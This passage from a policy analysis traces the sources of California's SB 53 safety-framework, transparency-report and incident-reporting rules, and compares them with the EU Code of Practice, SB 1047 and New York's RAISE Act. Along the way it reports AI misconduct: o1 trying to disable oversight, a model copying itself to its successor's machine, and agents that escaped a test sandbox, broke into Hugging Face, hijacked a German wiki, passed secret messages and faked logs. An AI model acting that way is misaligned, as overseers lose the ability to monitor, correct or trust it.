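The group also described tests in which models behaved deceptively. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of the cases where researchers made it appear that the model was being monitored and would be shut down. The group warned that capable models might learn to deceive people, including by "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and said that oversight should also cover models used inside companies. Nothing in this passage suggests a European source. SB 53 uses the same three words in its framework topic on internal use. The match is weak evidence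 on its own, but the shared subject makes it a plausible sign that SB 53 drew on the report.

The report took some examples for its transparency advice from Europe, but little of the reasoning behind it. Its advice on third-party assessment and incident reporting took nothing visible from Europe.

### What changed between March and June

CalMatters reported at the time that the March draft already highlighted AI rules in the EU, China and Brazil. The draft probably also included the passage on Annex XIII, since the final version still gives the EU threshold "as of March 2025".

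None of the main revisions that Bommasani and colleagues list at the end of the final report concerns the Code. They added a fuller discussion of policy in other jurisdictions, particularly at the federal level, and references to harmonising rules. They also more strongly criticised reliance on compute alone, put more emphasis on updating thresholds, and acknowledged that mandatory disclosure could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

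European influence is most likely in the references to harmonisation. Some commenters had worried about conflicting rules and mentioned the AI Act. The final report advises California to consider existing policies, possibly including those of other jurisdictions, and to "harmonize where appropriate" so that companies don't have to do the same work twice. This advice gave legislators a reason to look at European rules but didn't specify which ones to match.

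The stronger language on updating has a plausible American source. In April, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI urged the working group, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, to state plainly that AI laws need a way to update their thresholds. They warned that California bills would probably omit such provisions unless someone championed them. They suggested regular reviews, a designated agency with enough expertise, and a clause limiting how far an update could extend the law.

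Arnold and Bernardo did not mention the EU. Their comments may not have been decisive, since many others also asked for adaptable thresholds and the working group did not say whose advice it took. But the change can be explained without European influence.

### The people who worked on both texts

The European Commission announced the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs on 30 September 2024, one day after Newsom's veto. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced the full list, with the working group each person would help lead. Four of the thirteen also appear in the California report.

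| Person | Role in the Code | Role in the California report |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair for transparency | Lead writer |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair for internal risk management and governance | Member of the writing and editing group |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair for internal risk management and governance | Reviewer of the March draft |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair for technical risk mitigation | Reviewer of the March draft |

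Bommasani had by far the most influence on the California report. The final text of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, lists him on the Transparency chapter but not on the Safety and Security chapter, which is the part that most resembles SB 53.

Reuel is a more direct link to the safety duties. Her group in Brussels dealt with how companies manage risk internally, which is much of what a safety framework describes. Her role in California is less clear, because the report says only that members of its writing and editing group did varying amounts of drafting, editing and analysis of feedback, and it doesn't attribute any section to her. Anderljung and Bengio were two of 24 outside reviewers.

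Other ties were looser. Marietje Schaake, who chaired Reuel's group, is a fellow at the Stanford institute that Li co-directs and had written about open models with Bommasani. Singer had written a paper on American AI leadership with Nitarshan Rajkumar, another of the Code's vice-chairs. The California report cites both works. It also cites a paper Anderljung co-wrote on responsible reporting by AI developers when it discusses what companies should disclose and to whom.

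All this shows that ideas could easily have travelled between Brussels and California, and that ignorance can't explain why the report doesn't mention the Code. The two projects even collected comments at the same time in spring 2025. The European Commission accepted written feedback on the Code's third draft until 30 March, and the California group accepted comments until 8 April.

But in such a small field, the overlap is much weaker evidence that any particular recommendation came from Europe. The chairs also had to combine comments from hundreds of participants, so the Code doesn't reliably show what any one of them believed.

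Bommasani had published on thresholds, transparency reports and protections for researchers before he took on either role. He could have brought the same ideas to both projects, in which case neither text borrowed from the other. The California draft could also have influenced the final Code, which came out almost four months later.

The California report doesn't recommend tiers of systemic risk, a report to a regulator on each model, or mandatory outside evaluation, which are all distinctive features of the Code. It would probably have recommended some of them if these people had carried the Code's approach to California.

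## Where did SB 53's safety frameworks and model reports come from?

Most of what SB 53 requires in a safety framework or a model report can be traced to sources other than the Code. The bill's drafters drew on the vetoed SB 1047, the California report and documents that AI companies had already published. The bill already contained five of the ten framework topics, and part of a sixth, on 8 July 2025, two days before the final Code came out. The Assembly added the rest over the next two months, when it could have used the Code, but most of these additions more likely came from other sources.

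The best evidence is two analyses by the staff of an Assembly committee. Before hearing a bill, California committees publish an analysis that summarises the text, explains planned amendments and quotes letters from supporters and opponents.

### What the sponsors and the committee credited in July

The first analysis is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July. It covers the 8 July version of the bill, which required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe nine things "in specific detail", including how the company tested for catastrophic risks, reduced them, and protected its model weights.

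The document's name and several of its subjects came from SB 1047. Wiener kept the document but dropped SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee briefly revived a weaker form of SB 1047's shutdown requirement by asking developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the bill no longer included this by September.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help draft it. Secure AI Project and its allies wrote in a letter that the California report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and that publishing a protocol was in line with what companies had already promised to do. They traced the items on internal use and cybersecurity to the report, and other items to the Foundation Model Transparency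 Index, Stanford's scorecard of what companies disclose.

The sponsors had good reason to emphasize the California report, because Newsom had commissioned it after vetoing their last bill and would decide whether to sign this one. Still, some of their claims are specific enough to check. The item on internal use does share the report's wording on oversight. The July bill also had an item on how far outsiders could reproduce a company's risk assessments, and the Stanford index scores companies on much the same thing. The Assembly later removed that item, which was the clearest trace of the index in the bill.

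The committee credited Europe once, naming the AI Act, along with SB 1047 and the California report, as an inspiration for the bill's flexible rules on who is covered. The committee's discussion of protocols and model reports cites no European text. This omission is better evidence than the one in SB 53's findings, because the committee's staff were willing to credit the EU where they saw a connection.

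The committee's main addition to the protocol was capability thresholds. Its staff thought the bill had too much about testing procedures and too little about which results would matter. They quoted two company documents they had found in the California report. One was Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which included an early warning on cyberattacks. In the other, an April 2025 system card, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

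The committee wrote that thresholds were "ubiquitous" among developers and that outside experts could test a model against them to check a company's claims. Wiener agreed to require developers to state their thresholds, how they would tell whether a model had reached one, and what they would do if it had.

The final Code, which also requires tiers of risk, was published six days before the hearing. The committee could have taken the idea of tiers from it, but didn't need to. It gave a full explanation based on company documents, and the amendment sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as the companies do. The Code's tiers are part of a test of whether risk is acceptable, which the amendment lacks.

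### How the protocol became a framework

By 5 September the protocol had become a "frontier AI framework". The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't explain the new name.

If the drafters had been following the Code, they could have changed one word to get its term, "safety and security framework". Instead they dropped "safety and security", the words the two names shared. Meta, by contrast, calls its policy the "Frontier AI Framework", according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies.

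The match with Meta's name may be a coincidence. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the bill never defined a "frontier" model. The Assembly then rewrote the bill around "frontier models" and "frontier developers", so "frontier" was bound to appear in the document's name too, alongside the industry's usual "framework".

The California Legislature also changed the bill's findings. In July, it wrote that developers had voluntarily committed to creating "safety and security protocols". In the final act, it called these documents "frontier AI frameworks". Both were the Legislature's own terms for what companies were already doing.

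The final act requires less detail than an earlier version of the bill. A developer has to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. In July, the trade groups had objected to describing security measures in detail, which they compared to a bank publishing the locations of its cameras. They also worried that a company would be stuck with a safeguard it had described even after finding a better one. In September, the same groups thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail. Their objections are enough to explain the change without the Code.

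Standards, governance and updating are the new topics most likely to have come from the Code, because the Assembly added them after the Code was published.

**Standards.** A framework must describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This requirement probably didn't come from the Code. The Code's list of framework contents has no such item, and the Code often asks for more than best practice. The 8 July bill already required that updates to its definition of a large developer reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". The trade groups had also suggested that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks.

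**Governance.** SB 53 requires companies to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure they carry out their frameworks. Measure 8.1 of the Code is much more specific and has companies assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, including oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks", which is a little closer to SB 53's wording. But the wording is ordinary, and a drafter who wanted a lighter version of Measure 8.1 could easily have arrived at it too.

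artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists creating, implementing and updating safety frameworks as the Code's first commitment for companies. SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days. That 30-day rule was already in the 8 July bill. The Code also includes a yearly review, but regular reviews were common in company policies and other bills.

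### The ten topics side by side

The last column of this table lists sources that share a distinctive phrase with SB 53. "None" means the texts cover the same subject but share no distinctive phrase.

| Framework topic in SB 53 | In the bill by | Nearest part of the Code | Nearest other source | Close wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | 5 September | No separate item | 8 July bill's rule on updating definitions | 8 July bill |
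| Capability thresholds | Mid-July | Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Google and OpenAI model documents | None |
| Mitigations | 8 July | Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) | SB 1047, company policies | None |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | 5 September | Go/no-go decisions (Measure 4.2) | 8 July bill's rule on explaining releases | None |
| Third-party assessment | 8 July | External evaluators | SB 1047, California report | None |
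| Updating the framework | Partly 8 July | Updates (Measure 1.3) | Company policies | None |
| Security of unreleased model weights | 8 July | Security mitigations (Commitment 6) | Seoul commitments | Seoul commitments |
| Responding to critical safety incidents | 8 July | Incident reporting (Commitment 9) | California report | None |
| Internal governance | 5 September | Responsibilities (Measure 8.1) | Seoul commitments | Seoul commitments (slight) |
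| Risks from internal use | 8 July | Framework covers models in use (Measure 1.1) | California report | California report |

The Code has a counterpart for nine of the ten topics, but an earlier source can explain any distinctive phrase that SB 53 shares with the final Code on these topics. Even "unreleased model weights" appears in a list of good practices in the Seoul commitments.

SB 53 also doesn't require the written risk scenarios and probability estimates that would have suggested borrowing from the Code. Their absence is only weak evidence against borrowing, since Wiener wanted a bill with light requirements and might have left them out anyway.

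### The report on each new model

Companies already published model cards or system cards when they released a model. In July, the committee complained that these cards varied so much in detail that some models could look safer than they were. SB 53's transparency report is largely an attempt to make such documents mandatory and more consistent. The final act lets a company comply by including the required information in its system card.

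| Transparency report in SB 53 | Counterpart in the Code | Nearest other source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model (all frontier developers) | Model Documentation Form, in the Transparency chapter | Model cards |
| Summary of risk assessments and their results | Model Report, with a justification that risk is acceptable | System cards, California report |
| Extent of third-party involvement | Model Report's account of external evaluations | California report |
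| Other steps taken under the framework | Model Report's account of mitigations | System cards |

All of these match the Code in subject rather than wording.

The July version had more requirements. A company would have had to state how much access it gave outside evaluators before release, whether those evaluators were independent, and how it limited what they could say. It would also have had to explain why it decided to release the model. The sponsors traced that last requirement to the California report's remarks on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

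The final act requires only summaries, and the "extent" to which third parties were involved. This is close to what Anthropic proposed on 7 July, the day before Wiener's rewrite. Transformer reported that week that Anthropic wanted a law under which companies would publish system cards that "summarize" their tests, results and mitigations. The committee cited the proposal in July when it added a revenue threshold, so people working on the bill had read it. The proposal is a plausible source for the move to summaries, although other companies also wanted to disclose less.

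The list of basic facts that every frontier developer must publish, which the Assembly added between mid-July and September, is the part most likely to have been borrowed from Europe. It covers the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The AI Act's Annex XI, public since 2024, requires providers to document a model's release date, types of input and output, intended tasks and acceptable use policy. The European Commission offers a form for recording this kind of information as part of the Code's Transparency chapter.

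Four of California's seven items are therefore also in the EU AI Act's list. But only the Act asks for the model's architecture, number of parameters and licence, and only SB 53 asks for contact details and languages. Model cards explain the overlap at least as well. The template that Google researchers proposed in 2019 already included the model's date, its intended uses, uses to avoid, and where to send questions. The committee compared the transparency report to model cards, so they are the more likely source.

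### Similar documents, different duties

Measure 4.2 of the Code requires companies to base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. SB 53 instead requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding on a release. A company could conclude that a model was very dangerous, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway without breaking this part of the law, if its own framework allowed the release.

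Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 sets no standards or methods of its own. But the act holds a company to its published framework. The 8 July version of the bill required large developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and the final act adds the words "comply with".

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for failing to provide a safeguard they committed to. The July version would have partly addressed this by having outside auditors report any passage too vague to show whether the company had complied, but the Assembly dropped the audits. The remaining check is mostly public pressure, since anyone can compare the published frameworks and see which are vague. A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and give a reason.

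The AI Office receives the full document, but California's authorities do not. In California a company may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can. It must keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies.

The two texts differ largely because the Code is a guide to meeting the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, while SB 53 does not rest on any such general duty. After the veto, Wiener relied on disclosure instead, in line with the California report's "trust but verify" approach. The legislature acknowledged in the act that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care.

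In practice, companies can write much of the two documents together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (November 2025), a sample for developers, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on company policies and SB 53. It is good evidence that the requirements overlap, but it doesn't show where California's came from.

### Reports on internal use

The framework topic with the least precedent is developers' internal use of their own models. A developer might have a new model write code or run experiments for months before releasing it. The committee thought this mattered because the most serious risks could appear well before release, when there would be no transparency report.

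The 8 July bill required companies to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they chose and stated in days. By September, the bill instead required large developers to send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information.

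The trade groups still objected, calling the three-month cadence "unnecessary" and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal the reports. The security concern was reasonable, since a collection of reports on the weaknesses of unreleased models would be an attractive target. But the law requires summaries rather than full assessments, and it doesn't set how often a company must assess its models.

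The subject almost certainly came from the California report, given the shared phrase and the sponsors' letter. The schedule must have come from elsewhere, because the passage the committee quotes doesn't propose one.

The Code is also an unlikely source for regular reports on models that remain inside the company, because it doesn't require them. The law firm Kennedys notes that the Code's framework covers models a company is developing or using as well as those on the market. But the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, and the Code then requires updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

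A closer American precedent is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, which would have required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the department every quarter, whether or not they released the models. The rule never took effect. Like SB 53, it had that compute threshold and a three-month interval, and would have sent information about unreleased models to a government office. Neither committee analysis mentions the rule, and quarterly reporting is common in business, so any link to SB 53 is only a guess.

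The change from publication to confidential filing brought SB 53 closer to the Code, under which sensitive information also goes to a regulator. The committee attributed the change to opposition concerns, and the trade groups' complaints about security are enough to explain it.

### How outsiders described the likeness

The Transformer newsletter that covered the final Code also described Wiener's rewritten bill as "like an even lighter touch version" of it. That was a fair description of the July text, which required similar documents but set fewer rules for their content. Transformer did not claim that Wiener had copied the Code.

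That month, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might indicate the norms that would shape expectations worldwide. Singer and Phillips-Robins, by contrast, wrote in October that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" were watching California, and that SB 53 offered a blueprint for transparency rules. They named the California report as a source for the law but named no European source. Singer was a lead writer of that report, so he was well placed to know the law's sources, though he also had some reason to emphasise the report's role.

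The fullest comparison is *Toward a Federal Framework*, published in 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It covers six state bills, the Code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. It finds that all nine include a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and publication of the framework. The texts differ much more in scope. The Code covers more models than the state bills, and it includes risks they leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

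CSIS doubts that the similarity is a Brussels effect and attributes it to "coevolution". It says many of the same companies, civil society groups and experts, including Bengio and Bommasani, worked on the different texts between 2023 and 2025, and ideas passed among them in several directions. It also points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which came before both the Code and the state bills.

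This account is plausible, but it would fit almost any pattern of similarities. The four shared features are very broad, and a careful drafter who had never seen the Code would probably have included risk assessment and mitigation. The count also leaves out the difference on publication, because CSIS treats the Code's occasional summaries as enough.

The committee analyses tie the thresholds to Google's and OpenAI's documents, the provisions on internal use to the California report, and the lighter wording to objections from trade groups. This doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas with Brussels, but such an exchange would explain little more about these provisions.

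## Where did the incident reporting rules come from?

Incident reporting is the part of SB 53 most likely to have drawn on European rules. The AI Act made it a legal duty in 2024, a year before Wiener included a reporting duty in his bill. But most of the American rules have closer American sources. New York's 72-hour deadline came from SB 1047, which also covered some of the incidents on California's first list. California's 15-day deadline matches the EU's and could have come from the AI Act, though nothing in the committee's analyses shows that it did.

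### What companies have to report, and when

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes. Under Article 3, an incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

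The Code uses these categories and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

SB 53's "critical safety incident" covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
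- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The amended RAISE Act uses the same definition.

The European definition covers much more everyday harm. If a model gave a hospital bad advice and one patient died, the provider might well have to tell the AI Office. It would not have to tell California, because nobody had lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

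METR gives the deadlines under each set of rules:

| Rules | Deadline | Type of incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 days | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| Code | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | AI Office |
| Code | 10 days | Death | AI Office |
| Code | 15 days | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office |
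| SB 53 | 24 hours | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Any critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | 24 hours | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Any critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services |

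The Code also requires more than California does after the first report. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and its reports must include an analysis of the root cause. California requires the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

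### Europe's deadlines came from medical devices

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The Code's drafters took three of their four deadlines from Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems and allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents.

Those deadlines are older than the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives manufacturers two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The AI Act's deadlines almost certainly come from the device rules, since two laws are unlikely to share the same three deadlines, and the same one for deaths, by coincidence.

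The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 73, and its source is unclear. The deadline is long by the standards of European cybersecurity law. The NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers sectors such as energy and banking, requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

### Did California take its 15 days from the AI Act?

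SB 53 already contained the 15-day deadline on 8 July 2025, so the deadline can't have come from the final Code. It could have come from the AI Act, which had been law for a year. The European Commission had included a 15-day limit in its first proposal for the Act in 2021.

It is unclear why SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident when Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given them 72 hours. The California report proposed no deadline. In their letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's sponsors credited that report for the bill's mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, but they gave no source for the 15 days.

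If the drafters were using Article 73, though, they took only its most lenient deadline and left out the shorter ones for deaths and infrastructure, which are the most distinctive part of the European timetable. The committee's staff credited the AI Act for the bill's flexible scope but not for its 15-day deadline, which they compared only with New York's 72 hours.

American law has other precedents for a 15-day deadline. Drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration "15-day Alert reports" about serious and unexpected side effects. The analogy is close because both the California report and the committee called incident reporting "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine. California also gives hospitals and clinics 15 business days to tell the state about a breach of patient privacy. California's drafters could have taken the number from either rule, or chosen half a month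 without following a precedent.

A rough calculation gives a sense of how little the match proves. The percentages here are guesses:

| Evidence | Chance if California used the AI Act | Chance if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-day deadline | 60% | 12% | 5 |
| No shorter deadline for deaths | 30% | 80% | 0.38 |
| No credit to the AI Act for the deadline | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

The ratios multiply to about 1.25, which would raise an initial 25% estimate that California borrowed the deadline to about 29%. Different guesses would change the result, but borrowing would become the better explanation only if deadlines of that length were much rarer in American law or the missing deadlines were much less surprising.

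The committee's excerpts from the opposing trade groups' letters don't help to settle this, because they contain no comparison with Europe. The groups complained in July and September that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but they conceded that the period itself might be reasonable.

### New York's 72 hours came from SB 1047

The origin of New York's 72-hour deadline is much clearer. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had happened. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same deadline and phrase. It also repeated SB 1047's list of incidents, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The New York drafters must have copied these provisions from SB 1047 or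 from a text based on it. Illinois, whose frontier AI law takes effect in 2027, also chose 72 hours.

SB 1047's drafters probably took the number from cybersecurity law, where it was already common:

| Year | Rule | When the 72 hours start |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | US Defense Department rule for contractors | Discovery of a cyber incident |
| 2016 | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Awareness of a personal data breach |
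| 2017 | New York rule for banks and insurers | Determination that a cybersecurity event has occurred |
| 2022 | US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

The Defense Department was using a 72-hour deadline before the EU adopted the GDPR, the most famous of these rules, though the GDPR may have helped make 72 hours seem normal. The wording of SB 1047 is also closer to the 2022 American law. In both, the 72 hours run from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while in the GDPR they run from when an organisation becomes aware of a breach. If European law influenced the number at all, it was probably through general rules on data breaches rather than the AI Act.

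The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline was already in the bill when reports were still supposed to go to New York's attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The deadline therefore probably didn't come from the state's Department of Financial Services, which will now receive the reports and also enforces the 2017 rule for banks and insurers.

### Why California added a 24-hour deadline

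The committee justified the 24-hour deadline by contrasting it with New York's 72 hours. In July its staff asked whether an effective response needed faster notice, and whether the Attorney General was the right person to handle an emergency.

Wiener agreed to require a faster report in emergencies, in addition to the ordinary one. New York's bill helped produce this Californian rule, and New York later adopted the same emergency deadline.

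The committee didn't explain why it chose 24 hours. American and European cybersecurity laws both use 24 hours for some notices, but a day is an obvious choice for an emergency, so the committee may not have borrowed it from them. The Code is an unlikely source because its shortest deadline is two days and depends on the type of harm that has occurred, not on imminent danger.

The emergency rule is narrower than the committee seems to have intended. The staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If nobody had yet used the weapon, there might be no harm from a catastrophic risk, no loss of control and no deception by the model. On a literal reading, the developer would not have to make the emergency report until someone was hurt.

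### Models that deceive their developers

SB 53 has included a category for deceptive models since 8 July, and SB 1047 had no exact equivalent. SB 1047 covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, either of which could involve deception. SB 53's category is more specific because it requires the model to use deception against its own developer.

The California report's warning about deceptive models is a plausible source for the idea. The committee's staff quoted that warning when they explained the provisions on internal use. They also described several experiments, including one in which a model due to be replaced copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. But they presented these as background on loss of control and gave no source for the incident category.

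The exception for tests makes sense given those experiments. Researchers often try to provoke deception to study it. Without an exception, a company that tested its models carefully would have more to report than one that didn't.

The Code has no equivalent category. A model stealing its own weights could be reportable as a cybersecurity breach, but a model that hid its actions from its developer without causing a breach or any of the listed harms would not trigger any of the Code's deadlines. California's law requires more than the Code on this point, which is good evidence that its drafters did not just shorten the European list.

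### How California's list shrank

The Assembly first lengthened the list and then cut it sharply. The committee's July amendments added a fifth event, a model reaching one of its developer's own capability thresholds for the first time. This addition followed from the decision to make companies state their thresholds. The Assembly had removed it by 5 September.

| Event | 8 July | After the July hearing | 5 September |
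|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or property damage | If it causes death, injury or property loss | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | No change | Must also demonstrate materially higher catastrophic risk |
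| First crossing of a capability threshold | Not covered | Reportable | Not covered |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrower definitions among the changes made to address opposition concerns. The trade groups had asked Wiener to remove "vague triggers". They had also argued that a developer couldn't report incidents in systems it did not control, which other companies had built on its model.

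Although other changes lightened the duty to report incidents, the September bill extended it to every developer of a frontier model. The July version had covered only large developers. The September bill also had developers report to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General.

The change in how SB 53 treats stolen weights is the most useful one for tracing influence. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 both covered thefts that had not yet hurt anyone. The final Code, published on 10 July, made such thefts reportable within five days. Eight weeks later, the Assembly removed them from SB 53. If legislators were using the Code as a model for this part of the bill, they did not follow it on one of the most important incidents it covers.

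### Example 1: stolen weights, but nobody hurt

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a leading model. The developer discovers the theft the next morning, and there is no sign that anyone has used the stolen copy.

A company that had signed the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office, and would then have to send regular updates until it resolved the incident. A company that had not signed could more easily argue that it had nothing to report, because the AI Act's definition requires one of the listed harms, and a theft alone may not cause any of them.

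California and New York would require the developer to report the theft only if it led to a death or injury, by which time the hackers might have had the weights for months. The emergency deadline wouldn't apply before then, even if the developer knew that the hackers were planning an attack, because the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident.

But if the model had stolen its own weights by deceiving its developer, the developer might have to report the deception in both states, provided that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

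This gap is hard to justify on safety grounds. The best time to warn the authorities about stolen weights is before anyone uses them, and a confidential report would place little burden on the developer. Companies reasonably worry about having to report every minor intrusion, but a rule limited to confirmed thefts would have addressed that.

### Example 2: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) dates the disclosure to 21 July and says the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released.

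Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The first three categories clearly don't fit, since the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth is less clear. The law's exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. METR's investigators later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That could count as deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring.

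California would still have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A successful attack on another company by agents that hid their tracks seems to be at least some evidence of that. Snow made the statement before METR published its findings in late August, so it doesn't settle how the law applies to them.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right that the agents' behaviour matched the bill's list of incidents, since they acted without a user's request and got past OpenAI's controls. But SB 1047 also required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection under that bill.

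New York's RAISE Act was not yet in effect. It has the same definition, so it would leave the same doubt about deception. If the act had been in effect and the break-in had qualified, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the hijacking of the German wiki best, but it is less clear whether the duty to report applied at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the attack chiefly on an internal research model it had never released. That defence is weaker if GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already available in Europe.

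Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches here. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the break-in but that the Act may not cover future incidents. If a company uses its most capable models internally for months before release, some of the most serious incidents could happen before the European duty to report begins.

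### Did OpenAI report it?

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it filed a formal report on Hugging Face with California or the AI Office. A spokesperson said only that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Given Snow's statement, California probably did not require a report, though OpenAI could have sent one voluntarily.

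By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer, including the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The word "voluntarily" suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report.

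The Commission has been clearer about two other cases:

- **The German wiki.** OpenAI agents took over a dormant German website in the spring of 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI publicly confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.
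- **RubyGems.** OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known by this name, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The wiki case is more surprising, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The Next Web concluded that such an incident has no obvious deadline under the Code. OpenAI reported it anyway, perhaps because the duty's limits were unclear and the AI Office had just gained the power to fine companies. The Commission has also tried to make reporting less risky. It published a template in November 2025 and clarified that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting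 under the EU AI Act* explains.

Reporting deadlines don't help when a company doesn't notice an incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover of the German wiki.

### What California has disclosed about reports

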